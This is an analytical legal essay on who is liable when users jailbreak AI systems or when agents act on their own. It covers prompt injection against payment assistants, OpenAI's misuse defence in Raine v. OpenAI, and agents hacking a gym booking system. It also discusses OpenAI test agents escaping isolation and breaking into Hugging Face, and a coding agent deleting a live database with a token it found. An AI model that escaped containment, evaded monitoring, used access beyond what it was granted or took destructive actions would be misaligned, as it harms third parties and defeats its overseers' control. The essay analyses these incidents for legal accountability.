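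Conclusion: the person who defeated the safeguard is the only one liable.

The argument has some moral appeal, since most people blame the burglar rather than the locksmith. But US courts accept the claim about causation only in some circumstances, and they have largely abandoned the assumption that one party must bear the whole loss.

### Was there a safeguard, and did anyone defeat it?

A vendor can't use this defence if it switched off its payment check, because there was no check left to bypass. It also can't use the defence if its assistant bypassed the check unprompted, because no person did anything wrong. Even a working safeguard doesn't prove that the vendor took reasonable care.

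Whether someone "deliberately defeated" the check can also be disputed. The thief who hides instructions in an email clearly did. The consumer who rewords her request until the assistant pays a fake invoice chose her words deliberately, but she was trying to pay a bill. She may not have known that a safety check was blocking the payment, because a refusal can look much like a misunderstanding.

### Superseding cause and its main exception

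A superseding cause is a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts once readily treated deliberate crimes as superseding causes. The main exception appears in section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), an earlier version of the guide US judges now consult. If the likelihood of a certain act is part of what made the earlier party's conduct careless, that act does not relieve the party of liability, even if it is a crime.

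The exception nearly settles the assistant's case. It was careless to let software that reads strangers' email pay strangers without asking for approval, because somebody might email it an instruction to pay. The thief sent such an email, so his crime doesn't break the chain of causation.

A safeguard can help the victim by showing that the defendant expected the attack. In *Brauer v. New York Central* (1918), a train hit a wagon at a crossing in New Jersey and left the driver too stunned to protect his goods, which thieves then stole. The railroad argued that the thieves had caused that part of the loss. The court disagreed, noting that the railroad carried detectives on the train to protect its own freight and so knew about thieves. Similarly, a vendor that cites its prompt injection classifier in its defense shows that it expected prompt injection, which undermines any claim that the attack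 was unforeseeable.

The exception applies only if the vendor was careless to begin with. Suppose the assistant had shown the consumer the stranger's name and the amount, and the thief had separately tricked her into approving the payment. The vendor may then have taken reasonable care, in which case the negligence claim fails whether or not the thief's act counts as superseding. The harm must also be the kind of harm whose risk made the vendor's conduct careless. If the thief's email makes the assistant order a sofa, and the delivery van knocks down the consumer's fence, the vendor has a good argument that the damage to the fence falls outside the risk it should have guarded against.

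### The safety gate with a hole in it

*Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), from New York's highest court, is the best older authority for the vendor. Reed-Prentice made a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moulds. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a young worker's hand was crushed. A jury put 40% of the responsibility on the manufacturer and 60% on the factory. The court threw out the verdict against the manufacturer, holding that a manufacturer isn't responsible for a later alteration that destroys a key safety feature, however foreseeable the alteration.

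The same court soon narrowed this rule. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift with an easily removable overhead guard. The court let the injured worker's claim proceed because there was evidence that the manufacturer had designed the forklift to be used without the guard. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) concerned a meat grinder whose guard a supermarket had removed. The court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of using the altered machine.

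Unlike the hole cut in the gate, a jailbreak doesn't alter the product. The consumer types sentences into an assistant built to receive them, and the next customer gets the same safeguard she got. The vendor also keeps control of the assistant after the sale and can change it overnight, whereas Reed-Prentice had sold the machine more than six years before the accident. *Robinson* fits a downloadable model much better. If someone takes an open model, trains away its refusals and uses it to rob people, he has altered the product himself, on his own computer. The provider's position would be weaker if it had made the refusals easy to remove, as in *Lopez*.

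California, where many AI companies are based, gives manufacturers less protection. Under its standard jury instruction on product misuse, the manufacturer must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. As under the EU directive, an impatient user rewording a request is probably foreseeable, while an attack that takes a specialist weeks may not be. But a company can hardly call that attack unforeseeable if its own testers have already carried it out.

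### Four people who get past the check

The defence is weakest against a consumer harmed by an outsider's attack, because the consumer did nothing wrong and the vendor should have guarded against that risk. The EU directive reaches a similar result for defective products by not allowing liability to be reduced because of a third party's act.

The case is harder when a user talks an agent out of a refusal in order to steal from someone else. The user is committing a deliberate crime, and the victim may have no relationship with the vendor. OpenAI relies on similar facts in the Florida State University case when it denies that it could have known the gunman's plans. An agent vendor would have more trouble making that denial if its agent carried out the theft, because the vendor could have monitored or limited each step. Its best argument would then be that the attack took unusual skill and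 that no affordable limit would have stopped it without also stopping honest users.

Some users bypass a check out of curiosity and mean no harm. Suppose the consumer's brother borrows her phone, wants to see whether he can talk the assistant into breaking its rules, and deletes the photographs. He was careless with her property, so he may owe her the €1,500. But people have always experimented with new devices, and his carelessness is easier to foresee than a crime, so the vendor would struggle to argue that it was a superseding cause.

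If the person who got past the check is also the victim, courts usually consider her conduct under a different rule, comparative fault.

### Dividing the loss

Under comparative fault, a court reduces the victim's compensation by her share of the responsibility. California adopted the rule for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). In *Daly*, a driver was thrown from his car and killed after its door came open. His family blamed the design of the latch. General Motors replied that he was drunk, hadn't locked the door and wasn't wearing his seat belt. The court let juries reduce compensation for a victim's carelessness even when the product was defective. Earlier law had often forced them to choose between full compensation and none.

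Suppose a jury finds the consumer 40% responsible for rewording her request and the vendor 60% responsible for the missing confirmation step. If the law compensates her whole loss, she receives €3,300 of her €5,500. If the shares were reversed, she would receive €2,200 in California. In most other states she would receive nothing, because they bar claims by victims who bear about half the fault or more.

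How much the vendor owes also depends on how the state treats the thief's share of the blame. A jury might put 80% on the thief and 20% on the vendor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the consumer would collect €1,100 from the vendor and have to recover the rest from the thief. Under joint and several liability, which California keeps for economic losses, the vendor owes the full €5,500 and can try to recover the thief's share from the thief. The Third Restatement's volume on apportionment recommends the same result whenever a defendant is liable for failing to protect someone from a specific risk of an intentional wrong. Otherwise, a careless company would pay less the worse the attacker's conduct was, even though the risk of attack was the reason it had to be careful.

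### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has made a version of the misuse argument in a case about a chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that their son became psychologically dependent on ChatGPT and that it helped him plan his death. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that the chat logs in the lawsuit showed the chatbot discouraging him from seeking mental health help. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for breach of California's unfair competition law, wrongful death, and a survival action, which pursues the claims Adam would have had if he had lived.

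In a November 2025 filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that if the harm could be attributed to any cause, it was due at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company added that he should not have used ChatGPT without parental consent or bypassed its protective measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got past its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

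This answer combines several defences. "Unforeseeable use" is an argument that Adam's conduct was a superseding cause. Saying that he caused the harm "in part" is an argument for comparative fault, which would reduce the damages without defeating the claim. The reference to OpenAI's rules raises a separate question about the legal effect of a user's agreement to them.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Davies reports that Edelson also said the company had rushed the model to market without full testing and had twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If the family can prove that OpenAI weakened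 its own safeguard in this way, the misuse defence fails at the first two premises.

OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that a safeguard worked repeatedly, but the family could cite them as evidence that the system repeatedly detected danger and kept the conversation going. The family also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged Adam's messages many times and that no one at the company acted. A harmless explanation is a much less convincing excuse after dozens of warning signs than after one.

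Under an older rule, suicide breaks the causal chain. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant isn't liable for a suicide if the person could still understand and control the act, but may be liable if the defendant caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. OpenAI can rely on the first part of that holding. The family can answer with the main exception to superseding cause, arguing that if OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users from self-harm, self-harm was the hazard that made weak protection careless.

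The misuse defence in *Raine* appears to be undecided. On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California granted a petition, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed, to coordinate the case with 11 others. The order paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and barred new challenges to the pleadings in the meantime. The cases are now centralised in San Francisco, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated cases by 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

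The estate of a man who killed his mother and himself claims in federal court that ChatGPT drove him to it, while his mother's estate is suing in state court, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). A jury might reduce the award to the son's estate because of how he used ChatGPT, but it would have no similar reason to reduce the award to his mother's estate unless she was also at fault.

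State attorneys general are using bypasses as evidence against OpenAI. Eight of them sued on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, and rely on whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known of the dangers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The misuse defence is a poor answer to such allegations. If a company tells parents that its product is safe and children can easily get round the protections, each bypass supports the allegation that the statement was false.

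### What the bypasser faces

The thief is liable even if others are too. He must repay the €4,000 and cover the cost of restoring the photographs, and he has probably committed wire fraud. The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also makes it a crime to knowingly send a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Deleting data can count as damage. The quoted wording is broad enough to cover an instruction in ordinary English, so it is no defence that the thief wrote no code.

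The Act also lets victims sue, but usually only if the losses it recognises reach $5,000 within a year. These are mainly technological losses, such as the cost of restoring data. The consumer's €1,500 should count, but her stolen €4,000 may not, so she could fall short of the minimum unless the vendor's cost of investigating the attack is added. California's computer-crime statute has no minimum.

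In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because it covers people who enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not people who use permitted access for a bad purpose. On that reasoning, a consumer who rewords a refused request so that her own assistant pays a bill from her account is unlikely to have committed a computer crime, even if the vendor's terms forbid it. She probably would commit one if she used the same trick to reach other customers' files.

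It is unsettled whether a trained refusal counts as a barrier in the way a password does. The Court left open whether the limits that count must be technical or can also come from a contract. A classifier that cuts off access to a tool looks more like a technical barrier, whereas a refusal that a user can get past by politely rewording the request looks more like an instruction to the user.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes closing part of this gap with new offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails. Prosecutors would then not have to fit a jailbreak into a law about unauthorised access. But unless such an offence required intent to cause harm, it could also cover the curious brother and the researcher who tests safeguards to improve them. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the existing Act for good-faith security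 research, and a bypass offence would need a similar exception.

### The gym booking: an unlawful act nobody asked for

In the Australian gym booking case that Axios reported, the user asked for something lawful, but his agent allegedly hacked the booking system to get it. If he had broken into the system himself, he could have committed an offence under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, which covers unauthorised access to restricted data. But that offence requires that he intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and his request to get into a class doesn't prove either.

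His position would change if the agent had told him that the class was full, explained that it had found a flaw in the booking system, and asked whether to continue. A "yes" would be strong evidence of both intention and knowledge. So would sending the agent back the next week after learning how it had got him a place the first time. US courts also treat someone as knowing a fact if he believes it is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A user who tells an agent to do whatever it takes and not to report how may come close to meeting that standard.

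Mukherjee and Chang analyse a similar example, in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends and it creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The agents can't be sued, the user's request was too general to show that he wanted any copying, and the developer can argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine how directly the agent pursued a goal and how far it anticipated consequences, as stand-ins for intent and foresight. A court would then map the links between the agent's acts and the choices of users, deployers and developers. This could work well for dividing civil liability, but it is less persuasive as a basis for convicting the user, because how directly an agent pursued a gym place is little evidence of what a user knew if he saw none of its steps.

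Krook would go further and make users strictly liable, without proof of intent, for crimes that result from commonly known risks of agents. If it were commonly known that agents sometimes hack booking systems, the gym user could be guilty for sending one. This rule would make users more careful, but so would an order to compensate the victims, and a criminal conviction seems a harsh response to a request for a fitness class.

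Civil liability doesn't require guilty intent. The gym could claim damages from the user if a reasonable person would have supervised the agent more closely, and in California he couldn't defend himself just by saying the agent acted autonomously. He could argue that the gym's poor security contributed to its loss. The customer who lost her place has less to gain from suing anyone, because her loss is small and purely economic.

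### The provider's criminal intent

A company can commit crimes in the United States. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), federal courts have treated employees' acts and intentions as the company's own when the employees were doing their jobs and meant to benefit it. Prosecutors must still prove that someone at the company had the state of mind the crime requires.

For crimes that require an intention to help, a jailbreak is good evidence in the provider's favour. Suppose a user persuades a model to help him defraud pensioners after it has refused several times. The provider's employees knew that some users would try this, but they trained the model to refuse, and knowing in general that criminals use a product doesn't show an intention to help them. The answer could be different if employees knew about this particular user and kept serving him because he paid well.

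Some crimes require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Internal testing can count against the provider here, because it can prove that somebody knew about the risk. For example, testers might report a weakness that could get people killed, engineers might propose an affordable fix, and a manager might release the model without it to meet a deadline. The user's bypass of a safeguard is a weak defense if the testers predicted it in their report. Recklessness matters mainly when somebody dies or is seriously hurt. It wouldn't support a charge over the consumer's missing €4,000, because theft and fraud generally require intent.

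Courts treated such evidence differently in two cases about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in 1978, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a civil case, a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. Evidence that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger was central to that award. An AI company that ignores its test results should probably worry more about punitive damages than prosecution.

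Avoiding tests wouldn't necessarily protect a company from prosecution, because the rule against deliberately avoiding the truth applies to companies too. A provider that cancels a test because it expects bad results creates evidence of its own knowledge.

Courts have so far had few chances to apply these rules to AI providers. In *R v Chail* (2023), an English court sentenced a man who had gone to kill the Queen with a crossbow after a companion chatbot on the Replika app encouraged him. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime but did not focus on Replika's liability. Krook proposes holding developers accountable through corporate governance duties and strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Prosecutors would then no longer need to prove that an employee had a guilty mind, and a company could rely much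 less on a jailbreak as evidence of its innocence.

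## Agents that cross their limits unprompted: the OpenAI cases of 2026

The misuse defence applies only when there is a person to blame. The consumer's assistant might delete her photographs because they are the largest files, and pay a stranger whose name resembles the plumber's, without anyone having deceived it or talked it out of a refusal. The assistant can't owe her €5,500, because the law doesn't recognise software as a person. A court has to decide whose act the deletion was, or find another reason to hold someone liable for it. Under existing law, the agent could be compared to a tool, an employee or a dangerous activity.

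### Tool, employee or dangerous activity

If an agent is a tool, its actions count as its operator's. Courts have long treated computers this way. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Agency (2006) likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

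The tool view works well when one company runs the software and an outsider is hurt. It works less well for the consumer, because she gave the assistant its task but the vendor ran it on its own servers. If she is the operator, the law might treat the €4,000 as a payment she made herself. The tool view also gives little guidance on what the operator knew. Unlike a hammer, an agent may find a method that nobody considered, and some legal rules apply only to people who knew what was happening.

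The comparison with an employee holds even if nobody chose the act. An employer pays for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship and opened valves on the dry dock that held it, damaging the dock. Nobody had asked him to, and it didn't benefit the Coast Guard. The appeals court still held the government liable, because some damage of this sort is a characteristic risk of keeping a crew beside a dry dock. Similarly, mistaken deletions are a characteristic risk of selling software that tidies people's files.

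The main objection is that an employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. Ramakrishnan identified this gap in cases of fraud by AI sales agents. A court could ask whether a human assistant would have been careless to do the same thing, but it would be making new law. It would also have to decide whether the AI agent works for the consumer who instructs it or the vendor who built it.

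In the third comparison, liability does not depend on whose act caused the harm. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The English courts held that a person who keeps something likely to do mischief if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does. A similar rule makes the owner of a wild animal, such as a tiger, liable however strong the cage was. Traditionally, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew that particular dog was dangerous. Unlike a household assistant, a model that can break into other companies' systems looks more like the tiger than the dog.

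But the usual restriction to physical harm would exclude most losses agents cause. The activity also needs a sensible definition. "Running an AI agent" covers both sorting email and testing hacking tools, and few people would call both dangerous. A narrower category, such as testing hacking-capable models with their safeguards off, would be much easier to defend.

### What California's AB 316 forbids

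California has ruled out a fourth answer, that nobody is responsible because the agent acted alone. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that the plaintiff blames for a harm. Such a defendant may not assert as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

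The verbs "developed," "modified" and "used" cover nearly everyone in the chain. The model provider developed the AI, the agent vendor developed or modified it, and the deployer and the consumer both use it. If the assistant deleted photographs belonging to the consumer's sister, the consumer couldn't use the assistant's autonomy as a defense.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition doesn't create a new right to sue or make anyone strictly liable, so a plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove every element of the claim. The section also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The California Legislature amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence.

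The vendor cannot argue that it owes nothing because the assistant confused the two payees on its own. It can make the very similar argument that no reasonable vendor could have foreseen the confusion, and it might use the same logs to prove it. This argument is harder to win because the vendor has to show what a careful company would have known, and vendors now publish a good deal about how their agents fail.

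AB 316 may make more difference when a jury divides the fault. An agent is not a person, and probably not an "entity" either, so a jury shouldn't be able to assign it a share. If a jury could put half the fault on the assistant, the consumer might recover only €2,750 of her €5,500. Under AB 316 the people and companies involved have to divide the whole loss among themselves.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

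The best-known case of agents crossing their limits unprompted happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well agents running on experimental models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that its released products use to restrict hacking, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

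EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July and estimates they were inside its systems for about two and a half days. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had reached the internet despite controls meant to isolate them. It said the agents were looking for answers to their test tasks.

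Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but their instructions contributed to it, because the tests prompted them to hack, though only inside the test environment. A comparable human case would be a trainee locksmith who is told to practise on a dummy safe and instead breaks into the office where the exam answers are kept. His employer would say that burglary was not part of the job. A court following the reasoning in *Bushey* could reply that break-ins are a characteristic risk of training people to open safes, particularly if the employer left the office unlocked.

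When the intrusion happened, the classifiers were off and the isolation, which was supposed to be a fixed limit, had a flaw. Running such tests without classifiers is standard practice, as Anthropic said of its own incidents, so their absence alone doesn't show carelessness. But without them OpenAI depended heavily on the isolation, and a court would want to know how thoroughly the company had tested it.

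### Letters, subpoenas and a nonprofit's lawsuit

State officials reacted within two weeks. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, from states including Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve documents in 11 categories and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it was able to run them in a controlled way. They said only that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law.

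A letter like this doesn't oblige a company to stop anything, although courts can sanction a company that destroys evidence after receiving one. The list of reported warning signs may be the letter's most useful part in a later lawsuit. The attorneys general quoted press reports that an agent had left notes on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If the reports are right, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a break-out was unforeseeable.

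On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or its other consumer-protection laws. California served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September for a temporary order barring the company from developing models without independent oversight.

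On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in the first lawsuit over the intrusion to rely on AB 316. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but wasn't taking action. LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

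LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge business practices that break another law, in this case the state's computer-crime statute. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property itself. LASST was not hacked, so it relies on the dozens of working hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, provided the organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and not just preparing to sue. OpenAI could answer that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

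Knowledge may be harder to prove, since the computer-crime statute applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knowingly broke in and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

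Classifying the agents as tools or employees could decide whether the allegation about them helps LASST. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. LASST cites a report by the research nonprofit METR, which found that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. If the agents counted as employees, that text might be evidence of OpenAI's knowledge. If they were tools, it would show only what the models wrote, and LASST would need to show that a person knew or avoided finding out.

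AB 316 doesn't fill that gap, because an OpenAI executive who testifies that nobody at the company knew about the break-in is denying something LASST has to prove, not claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST's more promising evidence is about what OpenAI's staff did. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, a few days before the worst of the attack. Whether that amounts to wilful blindness depends on what the staff understood on those two days.

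### California's complaint of 16 November

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unidentified defendants. It makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on any of its allegations.

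Bonta chiefly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting and training. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

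According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the state's account of a private communication, and the count doesn't show how serious the incidents were. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity and had little or no impact. Details of the incidents might settle the disagreement, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide them. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of repeatedly obstructing the state's investigations. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

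Bonta writes of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the agents were the company's tools. But most of his case doesn't depend on whether the agents' acts count as OpenAI's own, because he blames OpenAI for its people's decisions to remove the safeguards, trust the test environment and carry on. This is a sensible way to plead the case, and it makes AB 316 less important, since the company can't attribute those decisions to an AI.

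The unfair competition claim covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Part of it concerns OpenAI's public assurances about how carefully it tested its models. Unlike LASST, the attorney general doesn't have to show that he lost anything himself.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as clean air or an unobstructed road. State governments have increasingly sued manufacturers on this basis. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a nuisance verdict against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it thought the state was extending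 the concept too far.

The claim against OpenAI would extend public nuisance law in a new direction. Bonta has to identify a continuing condition that a court can order the company to end, but the attack on Hugging Face is over. The allegation about 80 losses of control is therefore important, because it supports his argument that OpenAI's testing still endangers anything connected to the internet. OpenAI can respond that it has since strengthened its safeguards and monitoring. A court might also hesitate to treat the risk of future hacking as an interference with a public right, because most of the computers at risk belong to private companies.

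The state asks the court to end the alleged nuisance, order changes to OpenAI's business practices, and make the company return money or give up profits from those practices. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not. None of the reported demands would compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

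The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, and $44 million if each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face were. Counting misleading statements could produce a larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted the deceptive communications individually. An order changing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably affect the company more than any of these penalties.

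Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI companies have recognised. According to Boone, he pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also reported attacks by their models, so the complaint about selective treatment has some merit. It is weaker as a defence, because *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole industry can be careless, and a danger that every major laboratory has identified is one that OpenAI could foresee.

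### The federal investigation and Anthropic's warning to investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers' digital security. Axios reported in October 2026 that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation does not establish that any company broke the law.

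Under the FTC's governing statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone intended the injury, so it can largely avoid asking whose act it was when an AI agent misbehaved. It can also act before any injury occurs. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against a hotel group whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details, and rejected the argument that only the hackers were to blame.

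That test fits the consumer's assistant better than OpenAI's experiments. A household can't easily prevent its assistant from confusing two payees, and the vendor could make the assistant ask for confirmation at modest cost. The FTC would have to show a likely injury to consumers, but the direct victim in the Hugging Face incident was a company. The agency might argue that agents that can break into one platform can also reach the banks and hospitals that hold consumers' data.

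Anthropic has told potential investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported the warning the day after LASST sued OpenAI. Companies that sell shares must disclose significant risks, and they tend to disclose broadly because investors can sue over omissions. So the warning isn't an admission that Anthropic would be liable for what its agents do, but it makes it harder for the company to tell a customer later that nobody had considered the possibility.

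### What the OpenAI cases can settle

In the two California suits over Hugging Face, a court might decide whether a developer's internal tests count as business practices under the Unfair Competition Law, whether the risk of escaping agents can be a public nuisance, and how AB 316 works alongside a statute that requires knowledge. However, only a published appellate decision would bind other California courts, and OpenAI may settle before there is one.

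Neither suit can show how to divide a loss among several companies, because there was no separate vendor, deployer or customer. OpenAI trained the models, built the agents, gave them their task, removed the safeguards and ran the test environment. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI might argue, as AB 316 permits, that the platform's own security was partly at fault, but the dispute would still be between one attacker and one victim. In the consumer's case, she, the vendor and the model provider each controlled part of what went wrong.

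### PocketOS: four companies and one deletion

An accident in April 2026 is a better guide to the disputes that ordinary customers will have. PocketOS sells booking software to car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of how the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that the company's customers relied on. The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud company.

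By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for any operation, including deletion. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS's latest separate copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

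Each company could have prevented the loss, and each has a reason to say that another should have.

| Company | What it controlled | Its likely argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model provider | How readily the model takes destructive steps without asking | It supplied a general model and didn't choose the agent's permissions |
| Cursor, the agent vendor | Which commands the agent could run without approval | The customer supplied the environment and left a powerful token in it |
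| Railway, the cloud host | What the token could do, whether deletion needed confirmation, where the backups were | It carried out a valid command from an authorised account |
| PocketOS, the deployer | Where it kept the token, and whether it had a recent copy elsewhere | It relied on safety features that the other companies advertised |

PocketOS does worst if the agent is treated as a tool, because PocketOS was using it and so may, in law, have deleted its own database. If the agent is treated as an employee, it is unclear whether it worked for PocketOS or for Cursor. Treating the agent as a dangerous activity makes little sense for a routine programming job, and a court that did so would still have to decide which of the four was carrying it on.

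In California, AB 316 would stop Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS from using the agent's autonomy as a defence. It might not apply to Railway, because hosting a service that receives an agent's command may not count as developing, modifying or using the AI. Railway wouldn't need that defence anyway, since it can blame the companies that built and deployed the agent. AB 316 expressly allows those companies to blame Railway too.

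When Crane asked the agent to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list attracted a lot of attention, but it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what caused the mistake. The record of commands, the token's permissions and the location of the backups would be far more useful to a court, and they point to fixed limits that three of the four companies lacked.

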